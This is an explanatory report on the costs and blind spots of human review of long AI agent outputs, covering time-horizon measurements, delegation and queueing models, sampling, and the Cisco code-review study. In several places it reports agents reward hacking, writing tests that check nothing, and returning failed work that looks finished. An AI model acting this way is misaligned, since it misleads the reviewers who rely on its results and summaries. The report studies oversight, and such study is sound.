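# Human review of long AI agent outputs: what it costs and what it misses

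## What is being reviewed, and how the cost is measured

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a code editor. Agents now return work that would take a skilled person hours or days, and the person who asked for it often checks it only after the agent has finished, which is called post-hoc review. For example, an engineer might read a finished set of code changes the next morning. Approving each command before the agent runs it is a different kind of review, with different costs. Most of the evidence comes from software, because software teams record who changed what, who looked at it and when. Legal memos and market analyses have no test suites and often leave no record of who read them, so figures from code apply to them only loosely.

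### One handover

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to move a company's billing service from one payment library to another. Six hours later the agent opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that is reviewed before it joins the main code (Meta calls this a diff). This one changes 2,400 lines in 60 files. Merging it means accepting it into the main code, and customers' payments then run through it. The engineer also gets a trace, a record of the agent's steps (its reasoning text, commands, messages and screenshots), and a summary of a dozen lines in which the agent describes the change and reports that all tests pass.

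The product, here the changed code, is the part that will have effects later, and the reviewer can run and test it as well as read it. But the changes don't show what the agent tried and dropped, and a reviewer has to know the system well to notice a case that the agent never handled. The changes also don't show side effects elsewhere, such as a row that the agent deleted from a live database while testing. Passing tests don't guarantee that the agent did the job, because it can satisfy the tests without doing it, which researchers call reward hacking. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a synthesis of other people's studies, cites SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long coding tasks, whose creators observed reward hacking in 13.8% of runs.

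Shortcuts and side effects are often easier to see in the trace, because it shows the commands in order, but traces can be very long. The SWE-Marathon runs averaged 27.2 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, that would take about 1,360 hours to read. Much of the count is probably the same text passing through the model again at each step, but even a fiftieth of it would take 27 hours. The reasoning text in a trace is also model output, and it may not give the actual reasons for an action.

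The agent's summary takes a minute to read. It can point the reviewer to the files that matter and may mention problems the agent could not solve. It will not mention errors that the agent did not notice or left out, so an engineer who merges based on the summary alone has not checked the work itself.

The billing job has a single checkpoint, a point at which the agent's work stops or changes hands and a human looks at it. The engineer could have set another after the first ten files. When there are too many runs to read, people choose which ones to open. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, does this. METR launches six runs of an agent on each task, about 1,000 in all, and uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspected reward hacks. Several people then review the flagged runs. The runs alone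 should in theory take about a day, but the whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because infrastructure and tasks break.

### Measures of a review

The detection rate is the share of the defects present that a reviewer finds. If the billing pull request contains ten defects and the engineer finds six, her detection rate is 60%. Outside an experiment, nobody knows the total number of defects, so researchers measure detection rates by planting errors, called seeded defects, and counting how many the reviewers find.

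Company data usually allow only defect density to be calculated, which is the number of defects found per thousand lines reviewed. Six defects in 2,400 lines give a density of 2.5. A careful reader of good code and a careless reader of bad code could both produce that figure, so density is not a detection rate. This matters for studies that infer from falling densities that reviewers miss more in large changes. Some defects are silent, meaning they trigger no failed test or other visible warning. For example, a refund routine that rounds every amount down by a cent might run unnoticed for months.

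Review load is the number of pull requests each reviewer handles in a given period. If five engineers share 100 pull requests a week, each has a load of 20. Company records show that loads have risen since coding agents arrived. The measure doesn't account for size, so a one-line fix counts the same as a billing migration. It also doesn't account for how carefully the reviewer read the code. A silent approval, one without written comments, may follow an hour of reading or none.

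### How long the tasks have become

The usual measure of the size of an agent's task is the time horizon. This is how long skilled humans need for tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from METR, introduced the measure. It estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024.

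To estimate the 50% horizon, METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures, p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, h is the 50% horizon, where p is one half, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the agent works or how much there is to review. An agent that succeeds is typically several times faster than the human, and twelve hours of debugging can end in a three-line fix.

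By early 2026 the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and adds that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses than measurements. METR (2026) had just enlarged its suite, called Time Horizon 1.1, to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them were 8 hours or longer. When a model solves some of the hardest tasks, few harder ones remain to set an upper limit on the estimate. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy," as Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite.

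That notice belongs to Time Horizon 1.1. In November 2026, METR went beyond that suite with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs. They considered none useful, although newer models now come out "borderline above the bar". Such a task has no automatic score, so a person has to assess every result.

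Two reanalyses give reasons not to take the hours too literally. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's 228 tasks with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the individual horizons are less certain. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 12-hour horizon could be 5 hours or 28 from this error alone.

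### What a 50% success rate means for the recipient

An agent's chance of success can differ widely between tasks near its 50% time horizon. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR looked at its results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again after a failure can help only on the tasks with mixed results.

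In the benchmark, a program marks each result right or wrong. The engineer with the billing migration has at most her tests, which are only a partial check. If she gets back ten jobs near the horizon, about five will be failures. If she catches 60% of those and rejects no good work, she will accept seven jobs, two of them bad, with no outward sign of which two.

Agents are more reliable on shorter tasks, though less so than one might expect. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* puts the model's time horizon on METR's older suite at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. Cutting tasks to roughly a tenth of their length raises the success rate from 50% to 80%, which still leaves a fifth of the results wrong.

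Agents do worse on real work than on the benchmark, whose tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in its November 2026 edition, estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. For tasks that take a human two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by kind of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam, a commentator sceptical of fast AI forecasts, compares such data with METR's chart. He reads the chart as showing that Claude Mythos Preview succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 4 hours. The equivalent task length is roughly 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after his own upward adjustment, and 9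 minutes at Google. Part of that gap arises because METR times people who have little context for a task, and an insider may need a fraction of their hours. Even so, somebody at OpenAI who hands over half a day's work can expect to step in about two times in three. The success rate doesn't show whether an agent that failed reported being stuck or returned something that only looked finished, which makes a great difference to the reviewer.

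### How much finished work comes through

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated how long an engineer without AI would have needed for each change that people merged into the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The estimates cover 7,524 pull requests from about 500 accounts between April 2025 and June 2026.

Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each read a pull request's title, description, line counts, commit messages and a sample of the changed code. Each then gave a single estimate of the hours an experienced engineer who already knew the codebase would need to produce exactly that change alone. Epoch AI took the median of the three estimates and spread those hours evenly over the days on which the pull request's author made commits. It then totaled the hours per person per day for only the project's 41 official collaborators.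 Epoch AI reports the resulting distribution of contributor-days (one person on one day) but no total hours for the repository.

| Quarter | Contributor-days | Days with 12 or more estimated hours | Days with 24 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

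Epoch AI reports that the share of contributor-days containing more work than an unaided engineer could do in 24 hours without sleep rose from 2% to 8%. The 2% comes from a partial quarter with only two such days. The third quarter of 2025 is a more reliable baseline, and it makes the rise steeper because only about three of its 422 contributor-days qualified. By spring 2026, there were roughly 69 such days.

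The models agreed closely on which pull requests were bigger, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but much less on how big they were. On the median pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, enough to change whether many days' totals exceed 24 hours. In a test on 20 pull requests, letting the models reason longer changed the estimates little. This shows that the estimates are stable, but not that they are accurate, because nobody timed a human doing the same work. METR had validated a similar method and found the models within a factor of two to three of human estimates. But its models read full agent transcripts, while Epoch AI's read only the final product, so Epoch AI does not claim that the validation applies to its own estimates. It also treats the hours as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built differently.

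The data are also incomplete for review, because the instructions told the models to leave out time spent waiting for code review and the data cover only merged changes. Reviewers also read work that they send back or throw away. In a Stanford dataset of 6,000 coding-agent sessions that Bhati cites, 44% of the agents' code ended up in users' commits.

### Four costs

Reading time is the most obvious demand of review, and the one that grows most directly with the size of the output. Review also takes the author's time. According to figures Bhati reports, the author of an average change at Google spends about 60 minutes actively steering it between sending it for review and submitting it. When an agent wrote the change, that work may be split between the agent and the person who requested the change.

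Reviewers have to regain context before they start reading. The engineer with the billing migration has spent the afternoon on something else, so she must recall what she asked for, which customers have unusual contracts, and why the old library had a special case for refunds. She would already know most of this if she had written the code herself. This effort seldom appears in data because a repository's timestamps do not separate it from reading.

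A pull request can wait two days for a review that takes twenty minutes, so the time from opening to merging can greatly overstate how much attention the change received. The wait still matters, because the main code keeps changing and the pull request may no longer fit it.

Errors that reviewers miss take the most work to trace. They show up later, often for someone else to deal with, as a customer charged twice or a week of rework. Bhati combines reviewer time, rework and escaped failures in what he calls a verification tax. Counting them together makes sense because a team can always shorten review by approving faster and then face more rework and failures later, and a record of review times alone will show that as an improvement.

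As agents hand over more finished work, how fast do the time and attention needed to check it grow? How many errors do human reviewers miss, and can they keep up with the volume of work?

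## Models of review time, missed errors and backlogs

Five simple models, each a line or two of algebra, show how review time, missed errors and delays should grow as agents hand over more work. Each rests on assumptions that fail in known ways. The worked examples use round, illustrative numbers to keep the sums easy.

### Delegating a task and then checking it

A person can do a task herself in H hours, or hand it to an agent and spend R hours reviewing the result. With probability p the agent's work is acceptable and she is done. Otherwise she discards it and does the task herself. Her expected time is R + (1 − p)H, so delegating saves time only if R is less than pH.

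Suppose a task takes 8 hours working alone, an agent succeeds at it half the time, and reviewing the output takes 1.5 hours. The expected time with delegation is 1.5 + 0.5 × 8 = 5.5 hours, and delegating saves time as long as the review takes less than four hours. Longer tasks shrink the gap between the review time and this limit. If the task grows to 16 hours, the agent's chance of success might drop to 25%, which leaves the limit at four hours. But the review now covers twice as much work and takes three hours. The expected time is 3 + 0.75 × 16 = 15 hours, so delegating saves only one hour out of 16.

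*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that OpenAI built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, estimates how long real tasks take to do and to review. On 220 of the tasks, the professionals reported needing 404 minutes on average. Expert graders, whose time was logged by software, took 109 minutes to review a model's version, 27% as long as the professionals needed to do the task.

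The paper's formula adds the model's working time to the one above. It sets p to the share of cases in which graders preferred the model's work to the professional's. GPT-5's share was 39%, and it took about 4.5 minutes per task. An expert who tried it once and redid any work that wasn't good enough would finish 1.12 times as fast as one working alone. If she kept requesting new versions until one was good enough, she would finish 1.39 times as fast. GPT-4o's share was only 12.5%, and an expert who tried it once would lose time. An expert who used GPT-5's work without looking at it would appear to be 90 times faster.

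The estimates for GPT-5 are probably too low, because work can lose a comparison and still be usable. When other experts rated the deliverables that had lost, about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and the most common was "acceptable but subpar". If the expert redid only the bad and catastrophic work, the same formula would give a speed-up of about 2.2. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, puts the speed-up between 1.12, if every failed draft needs a full redo, and 3.56, if every draft is usable and the expert still spends 109 minutes confirming it. With the same review time, an instant, flawless model would reach 3.7.

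The 109 minutes are a proxy for the time a working professional would spend on review. The graders ranked two or more pieces of work, which adds reading. But they didn't have to correct anything or answer for the result, so they may have read less carefully than a professional whose customers depend on the work.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer never makes mistakes. Suppose she notices bad work with probability d, and each bad piece she accepts takes c hours to fix later. The expected time becomes R + (1 − p)(dH + (1 − d)c). In the illustrative 8-hour task, if d is 60% and c is 24 hours, the expected time rises from 5.5 to 8.7 hours, which is longer than doing the task alone. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

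The person who delegated may never see that loss. She spends 3.9 of the 8.7 hours, reviewing the output and redoing the work she rejected. Whoever repairs the errors later spends the rest, so she appears to save four hours while the company loses time. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict, with workers choosing both whether to delegate and how hard to check. It shows that delegation can benefit the worker and harm the institution. Small changes in the ability of the worker or the AI can also cause a worker to switch abruptly from doing the task herself to delegating with checks, or to delegating without any.

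### Reading more lines in the same time

Suppose defects are scattered evenly through n lines of code, and a reviewer finds a fixed fraction of the remaining defects each minute. The share still hidden shrinks exponentially, and after t hours she has found a share of 1 − exp(−kt/n), where k is a constant that reflects her speed and skill. This formula comes from search theory, which the mathematician Bernard Koopman set out in a confidential report for the US Navy in 1946. His *The Theory of Search* (1957) covers how to distribute limited searching effort.

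Suppose the reviewer finds 80% of the defects when she reads 200 lines in an hour, and the code has one defect in every 20 lines. The table shows what happens if the change is longer but she still has one hour.

| Lines read in one hour | Detection rate | Defects present | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80% | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 400 | 55% | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| 800 | 33% | 40 | 13 | 27 |
| 2,000 | 15% | 100 | 15 | 85 |

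The reviewer finds more defects in the longest change than in the shortest, so she looks more productive by a simple count, but she also misses 85 defects in the longest change. The defect density she records falls from 40 per thousand lines to about 7, although the actual density is the same in every row.

To keep her detection rate constant, the reviewer has to spend time in proportion to the output's length. She would need 12 hours to review the billing migration's 2,400 lines at 80% detection, twice as long as the agent took to write them. Detecting 90% would take 17 hours, and 99% would take 34.

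Review time grows faster still if the parts of a change interact. Five files make 10 pairs and 50 files make 1,225. At an illustrative minute per pair, checking every pair takes ten minutes for five files and about 20 hours for 50. Most pairs of files in a real system have little to do with each other, so actual growth lies somewhere between the case where no files interact and the case where every pair does, depending on how the code is organised.

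Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, uses a different argument to conclude that human effort grows in proportion to task length. Liang treats a task as a sequence of decisions and assumes that a person must inspect a fixed fraction of them. A better agent lowers the fraction, but a task twice as long still takes twice the human effort. This conclusion nearly restates the assumption, and Liang calls the derivation "essentially bookkeeping".

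Liang calculates how often a person needs to check an agent's work. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without error only 37% of the time. To have an 80% chance of no errors between checks, a person has to check every 22 steps. If the agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, a check every 223 steps is enough. A tenfold lower error rate per step therefore cuts the number of checkpoints by a factor of ten, but making the task ten times as long cancels that reduction. Liang treats the steps as independent, whereas real agents sometimes notice and fix their own mistakes, so they would need fewer checkpoints.

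The exponential formula implies that a reviewer with enough time will find every defect. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a version in which some errors remain however long the reviewer reads. That is more realistic for an omission, such as a type of contract that the agent never handled, because no line of the change contains it. The formula also makes the first minutes of reading the most productive, but a reviewer who has just come from other work may spend them recalling how the system fits together. *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (de Guenin, 1961) describes the curve as fairly realistic for many military searches but with "definite drawbacks in others", and works out how to distribute effort for any detection curve.

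Lijo uses the exponential curve to work out when a reviewer should stop reading. She should continue as long as another minute is expected to save more than a minute of later repairs. Suppose she needs 5 minutes on average to find a defect if there is one, and fixing it takes 10 minutes immediately or 600 minutes later. She should then read until the chance that a defect remains is about 0.85%, and skip review only if the agent errs less often than that. Until the agent's error rate falls below this threshold, improving the agent shortens review but doesn't reduce the number of defects that get through. An agent with a tenth of the errors saves her about 11.5 minutes of reading per draft.

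In this model, a reviewer who believes the agent errs ten times less often than it does saves about 12 minutes per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once somebody has repaired the extra defects. She would need 352 checked drafts in a row without a defect before she could justify skipping review altogether.

Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked financial figures against company filings by looking up one line at a time. It caught 32% of seeded defects with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine, which covered every line. An exponential curve fitted better than a straight line, but the exponential formula never reaches 100%, and a reviewer can check every line of a short document. When Lijo told the reviewer that 3% of drafts were wrong, although the true rate was 30%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews. A wrong figure got through in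 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the reviewer knew the true rate. The experiment used a single AI system with its costs written into its instructions, so it is evidence about the logic of the model but little evidence about how people behave.

### Waiting for a reviewer

If review takes longer, work starts to queue. Suppose a team can complete ten reviews a day on average, and both the arrival of pull requests and the length of reviews vary at random. In the simplest queueing model, the mean time from a pull request's arrival to the end of its review is 1 / (capacity − arrivals) days. Eight arrivals a day give a mean of half a day, nine give one day, and nine and a half give two days. Going from eight to nine and a half arrivals is 19% more work, but it quadruples the delay. At ten or more a day, the mean wait grows without limit.

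The delays appear before the team reaches capacity because reviewers can't use an idle hour in the morning to review six pull requests that arrive at once in the afternoon. Waits would be longer than the formula gives if agents worked overnight and all delivered in the morning.

When pull requests arrive faster than a team can review them, the backlog keeps growing. If a team can review ten a day and 12 arrive, the backlog grows by two a day, so after 30 working days 60 pull requests are waiting and a new one takes about six days to reach a reviewer. Rework can push a team over capacity unnoticed. If one review in ten sends the change back for another round, nine new pull requests a day require ten reviews a day, which uses up the 10% of capacity the team seemed to have to spare.

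Bartolucci and Vivo show that the average time per task doesn't predict these delays well. In their formula, the wait before work begins also depends on how much task times vary, because one very long task holds up everything behind it. They compare people who need an hour for each task with people who spend half an hour reviewing an AI draft. In 15% of cases an error escapes the review and leads to a long repair, which brings the average with AI to 51 minutes. If a task arrives every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it, even though the average task takes less human time with AI. Above about 0.76 arrivals an hour, the wait is shorter with AI, because for a team close to its limit the lower average saves more time than the occasional long repair adds.

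The simple queue model fails because reviewers don't keep working at the same pace as the backlog grows. Every minute spent on one draft delays all the others, so Bartolucci and Vivo derive a rule for a reviewer who weighs that delay against the harm of a missed error. She skips every draft whose chance of containing an error is below a threshold, and the threshold rises with congestion. In their numerical example, it rises from 11% to 33% when risky drafts become more common, so she passes drafts unread even if they have nearly a one-in-three chance of being wrong. The rule doesn't assume she is lazy, and it shortens the queue but lets more errors through. These are predictions from a model, but delays at one company did shorten in this way. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that the share of merged changes that received substantive human review fell from about 48%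 to 21%.

A team can cap its reviewers' hours and openly decide which work to admit. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, proves that such a cap protects reviewers from overload, but that the backlog stays bounded only if admitted work does not exceed capacity in the long run. If demand grows at a steady rate, the admitted share must therefore fall towards zero at that rate. For example, if a team can review everything this year and demand doubles every year, it can review only half next year and a quarter the year after.

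### Review as the weak link

A team could also respond to faster coding by shifting people from writing to review. How much finished output this yields depends on how well one kind of work can substitute for the other. Economists often describe this with a constant-elasticity production function. For two inputs with equal weights it is

Y = (½X^r + ½V^r)^(1/r), with r = 1 − 1/σ.

Here X is the amount of code written, V is the human effort that turns code into a release, and Y is finished output. All three start at 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If code becomes 1% cheaper relative to human effort, a cost-minimising firm uses σ% more code per unit of human effort. If σ is zero, the inputs only work in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

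*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates the elasticity between AI and human effort at 0.25, which makes r equal to −3. If code output doubles and human effort stays the same, finished output rises by 21%, since (½ × ⅛ + ½)^(−1/3) = 1.21. As code output grows without limit, its term in the formula approaches zero and finished output approaches (½)^(−1/3), or 1.26 times its starting level. The table repeats the calculation for other, illustrative elasticities.

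| Elasticity of substitution | Gain in finished output from doubling code | Largest possible gain from code alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 100% |
| 1 | 41% | no limit |
| Very large | 50% | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.25, the first doubling of code gives most of the gain that more code alone can bring. If a team already writes ten times as much code as before, doubling its human effort would almost exactly double its finished output.

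Equal weights are a simplification. Demirer and colleagues found that releases rose by 30%, which is above the 26% ceiling. Either code carries somewhat more than half the weight, or developers also put in more effort. The human input in their estimate is broader than review and may include testing, deployment and deciding what to build, so the estimate doesn't measure how much of the bottleneck is reviewers' time.

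The function also leaves out the quality of what a team releases, so a team that approved changes without reading them would appear to have strengthened its weak link. The elasticity of 0.25 could also change. It describes how developers worked with the tools of the time, and it would rise if they found checks that need less human effort.

### Reading a sample

When people can't read everything, they can read a random sample. Suppose reviewers read 5% of an agent's outputs and recognise every bad one they read. If a single output is bad, they have a 5% chance of catching it. If fifty are bad, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If reviewers recognise only 60% of the bad outputs they read, that chance is still about 78%.

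Reviewing a sample lets a team discover a recurring fault, though not before it has done some damage. With a 5% sample, an average of 19 bad outputs go unreviewed before one is sampled. The team can also use the sample to estimate how common faults are. If all 100 outputs sampled from 2,000 are clean, the team can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%, which still allows for about 60 bad outputs. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one in a thousand are bad, it would need to review about 3,000 outputs and find no errors.

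The calculation depends on the bad outputs being scattered at random. If reviewers sample whole runs and all fifty bad outputs came from the same run, the chance of finding any drops back to 5%.

Whether it is acceptable to find errors late depends on how much harm the errors do before then. In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect more data and retrain the system. In such a situation, the system may behave badly for a while when the inputs change, but retraining corrects it before anything irreversible happens.

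In the formal version, ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, k is the number of decisions between collecting data and using a system trained on it, and T is the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss relative to an aligned system within a constant multiple of ρk√T. A hundred times as many decisions then allows only ten times the loss, so the allowed average loss per decision shrinks. Christiano notes that this guarantee holds for a simple class of learning problems and argues informally that neural networks should behave similarly. The bound is useful only if ρk, the most damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

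The same product is useful for post-hoc review, with k as the number of actions before somebody finds and fixes a fault. For example, the refund routine with the rounding error might issue 20,000 refunds, each a cent short, before a sample reveals the error. The damage is $200, which the company can pay back. An agent that deletes the only copy of the customer database does all its damage in one action. Reading every output afterwards instead of 5% would guarantee that the company learns of the deletion, but it wouldn't recover the data.

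To prevent a rare irreversible act, a company has to require approval in advance or remove the agent's ability to perform it. The company can also make the act reversible, for example with backups or a day's delay before payments leave. A pull request has such a delay built in, because reviewers see the code before customers depend on it. That protects the company from errors in the code, but it doesn't protect a live database that the agent used while testing.

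Reversible decisions aren't necessarily safe either. Christiano describes a world whose safeguards force every big change to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. AI could still cause great harm there if humans couldn't understand what it was doing, because many small steps could make things worse without anyone recognising them as bad. In the sampling example, a reviewer who can't recognise bad outputs won't catch any, even if she reads every output.

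### Checks that don't need a reader

In Liang's model, human effort is proportional to the size of the task because Liang assumes that somebody has to inspect the output. Liang notes that the effort of verification could fall to a constant if a machine can do the checking, as with formal proofs and automated tests. A proof checker is a program that confirms each step of a proof against the rules of logic, so the human needs to read only the statement that the proof establishes. That might take an hour whether the proof has 1,000 lines or 100,000.

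For example, if a task would take a person 80 hours and review always takes one hour, delegating saves time on average whenever the agent's chance of success is above 1.25%. The proof checker makes even an unreliable agent useful, because it can reject failures before anybody spends time on them.

People still have to specify what the work should do. In Liang's model, the effort this takes stays proportional to the number of new decisions in a task, because being able to tell whether an output is correct doesn't tell anyone what the correct output is. If the billing system has 40 kinds of contract, somebody has to decide how to handle refunds under each, and a test suite that covers only 38 will pass code that mishandles the other two.

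Tests can also be wrong. Bhati cites an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The auditors examined 138 tasks that one leading model did not solve consistently, and found material problems in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4% of them. Asking the agent to write its own tests doesn't solve the problem. Bhati also describes a study in which agents wrote tests about as often on tasks they failed as on tasks they solved, and many of the tests displayed what the code did without checking it against a required result. An engineer who relies on such tests for the billing migration has to read them too, and there will be more to read as the system handles more cases.

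## Studies of whether reviewers miss more in larger code changes

The search formula in the previous section implies that a reviewer who spends the same amount of time on every change will miss a larger share of the defects in bigger ones. Many software teams already limit reviews to 200 to 400 lines of code at a time, which fits this prediction. The limit comes from a 2006 study of one team at Cisco, but the study could not measure detection rates. Two later experiments with seeded defects measured them, but with changes of roughly 100 to 300 lines.

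### Where the 200-to-400-line rule comes from

Smart Bear Software, founded by Jason Cohen, sold a code review tool called Code Collaborator. Over ten months, 50 developers of Cisco's MeetingPlace conferencing software used it to review every change before it entered the shared code. Reviewers commented on individual lines and logged defects separately, and the author had to fix the defects and upload the files again until every reviewer was satisfied. The tool recorded the lines reviewed, person-hours and defects, which gave Smart Bear data on 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines.

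Cohen summarised the results in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. Reviewers found far fewer defects per line once a review covered more than 200 lines, so he calls 200 a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. They also found fewer per line when they went faster. He concludes that reviewers should go no faster than about 400 to 500 lines an hour, and that above 1,000 they probably aren't looking at the code. He advises stopping after about an hour, and expects reviewers to find around 15 defects an hour, with higher rates only in changes of under 150 lines.

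Smart Bear had a commercial interest in the results. It gave away *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, the book that contains the full analysis. Jack Ganssle, a consultant who recommended the book to readers of Dr. Dobb's, noted that it promotes the company's product, mostly in the last chapter. In *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, the blogger Mike Conley was wary from the first paragraph because the study read like a sales pitch. The finding most useful for sales was that reviews in a lightweight tool work well without meetings or printouts. A limit on the size of a change doesn't favour any particular tool, so commercial bias is less of a concern for that finding than Cohen's method.

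### Other reasons for density to fall

Cohen uses density to measure how effective a review was. When two people review the same code, the one who finds more defects did the better job. He also compares reviews of different code this way, which works only if every change contains the same number of defects per line.

Suppose reviewers find 8 defects in a typical 200-line change and 12 in a typical 800-line change. The number found per thousand lines falls from 40 to 15. If the small change contained 10 defects and the large one 40, the detection rate fell from 80% to 30%. But large changes often include renamed files or working code copied from elsewhere, so the large change might contain only 15 defects. In that case, reviewers found 80% of the defects in both changes.

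The Cisco totals suggest that much of the code was of this sort. If 50 developers produced 3.2 million lines in ten months, each averaged about 300 lines every working day, which is a lot to write by hand for that long. The average review covered 1,280 lines, more than three times Cohen's absolute maximum. Some of the total may be files that authors uploaded more than once, and a few huge changes could account for much of the average. Either way, the largest reviews probably differed from the small ones in more than length.

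Cohen considered this problem for a different finding. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had annotated the change for the reviewers beforehand, and the reviewers found hardly any defects. Cohen thought the authors might have caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes might have led reviewers to check only what the author pointed out. To find out, Smart Bear read a random sample of 300 of these reviews. Reviewers often argued with the notes and looked at other parts of the code, so Cohen concluded that the authors had fixed the defects first. His summary doesn't describe a similar check for large changes, although the same two explanations apply to them.

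Conley also objects that density falls with size even if reviewers find defects at a steady rate. At Cohen's figure of 15 defects an hour, a reviewer who spends an hour on each change records 75 defects per thousand lines in a 200-line change, 37.5 in a 400-line change and about 19 in an 800-line change. The density halves whenever the size doubles, with no threshold at 200 or 400 lines. If the reviewer spent two hours on the 800 lines, she would find 30 defects, and the density would be 37.5 again.

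Reviewers may still do worse on large changes, and the exponential formula predicts that they do if they always have just an hour. But in that case they do worse because they have less time per line, so the Cisco data can't show where a safe size limit lies, or whether a reviewer with enough time would need one.

The web page for SmartBear's *11 Best Practices for Peer Code Review* also exaggerates the finding, giving defect density as "almost zero after 400" lines. But 15 defects in an hour spent on 500 lines is a density of 30 per thousand lines, which is normal for mature code according to Cohen's summary. Density could be close to zero only if reviewers were skimming the large changes, or if those changes had very few defects.

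The finding about speed has a statistical flaw. Density is defects divided by lines, and speed is lines divided by hours, so the number of lines affects both. A reviewer who finds five defects in half an hour whatever she reads would record 50 defects per thousand lines on a 100-line change, at 200 lines an hour, and 10 per thousand on a 500-line change, at 1,000 lines an hour. The data would seem to show that faster reading makes reviews worse, although she found the same number of defects in the same time. Conley quotes the book's figure that density was below average in 87% of the reviews that went faster than 450 lines an hour. A few reviews with very high densities can raise the average so much that most reviews at any speed fall below it, so this figure is also less striking than it looks.

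Cohen's one-hour limit on reviews is his weakest inference. He derives it from his limits of 400 lines per review and 400 lines per hour, but together those limits mean that a 400-line review should take at least an hour. He also cites research showing that concentration drops after 60 to 90 minutes. That may well be true, but the Cisco figures in his summary don't test it.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises a 2009 study by Mäntylä and Lassenius, which found that most defects from industrial and student reviews concerned how easy the code was to understand and change, and didn't visibly affect what the program did. Cisco recorded the type and severity of each defect, but Cohen's summary counts all types and severities together. A reviewer of the billing migration could object to 50 variable names, record a high defect density, and still miss that some customers will pay twice.

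### The 70 to 90% figure and the speed of reading

SmartBear also promises reviewers that they will find 70 to 90% of defects (the "yield") if they read 200 to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes. This figure can't be a result of the Cisco study, though people often quote it as one, because nobody planted defects at Cisco or knew how many the code contained. Cohen's summary of the study doesn't include a yield.

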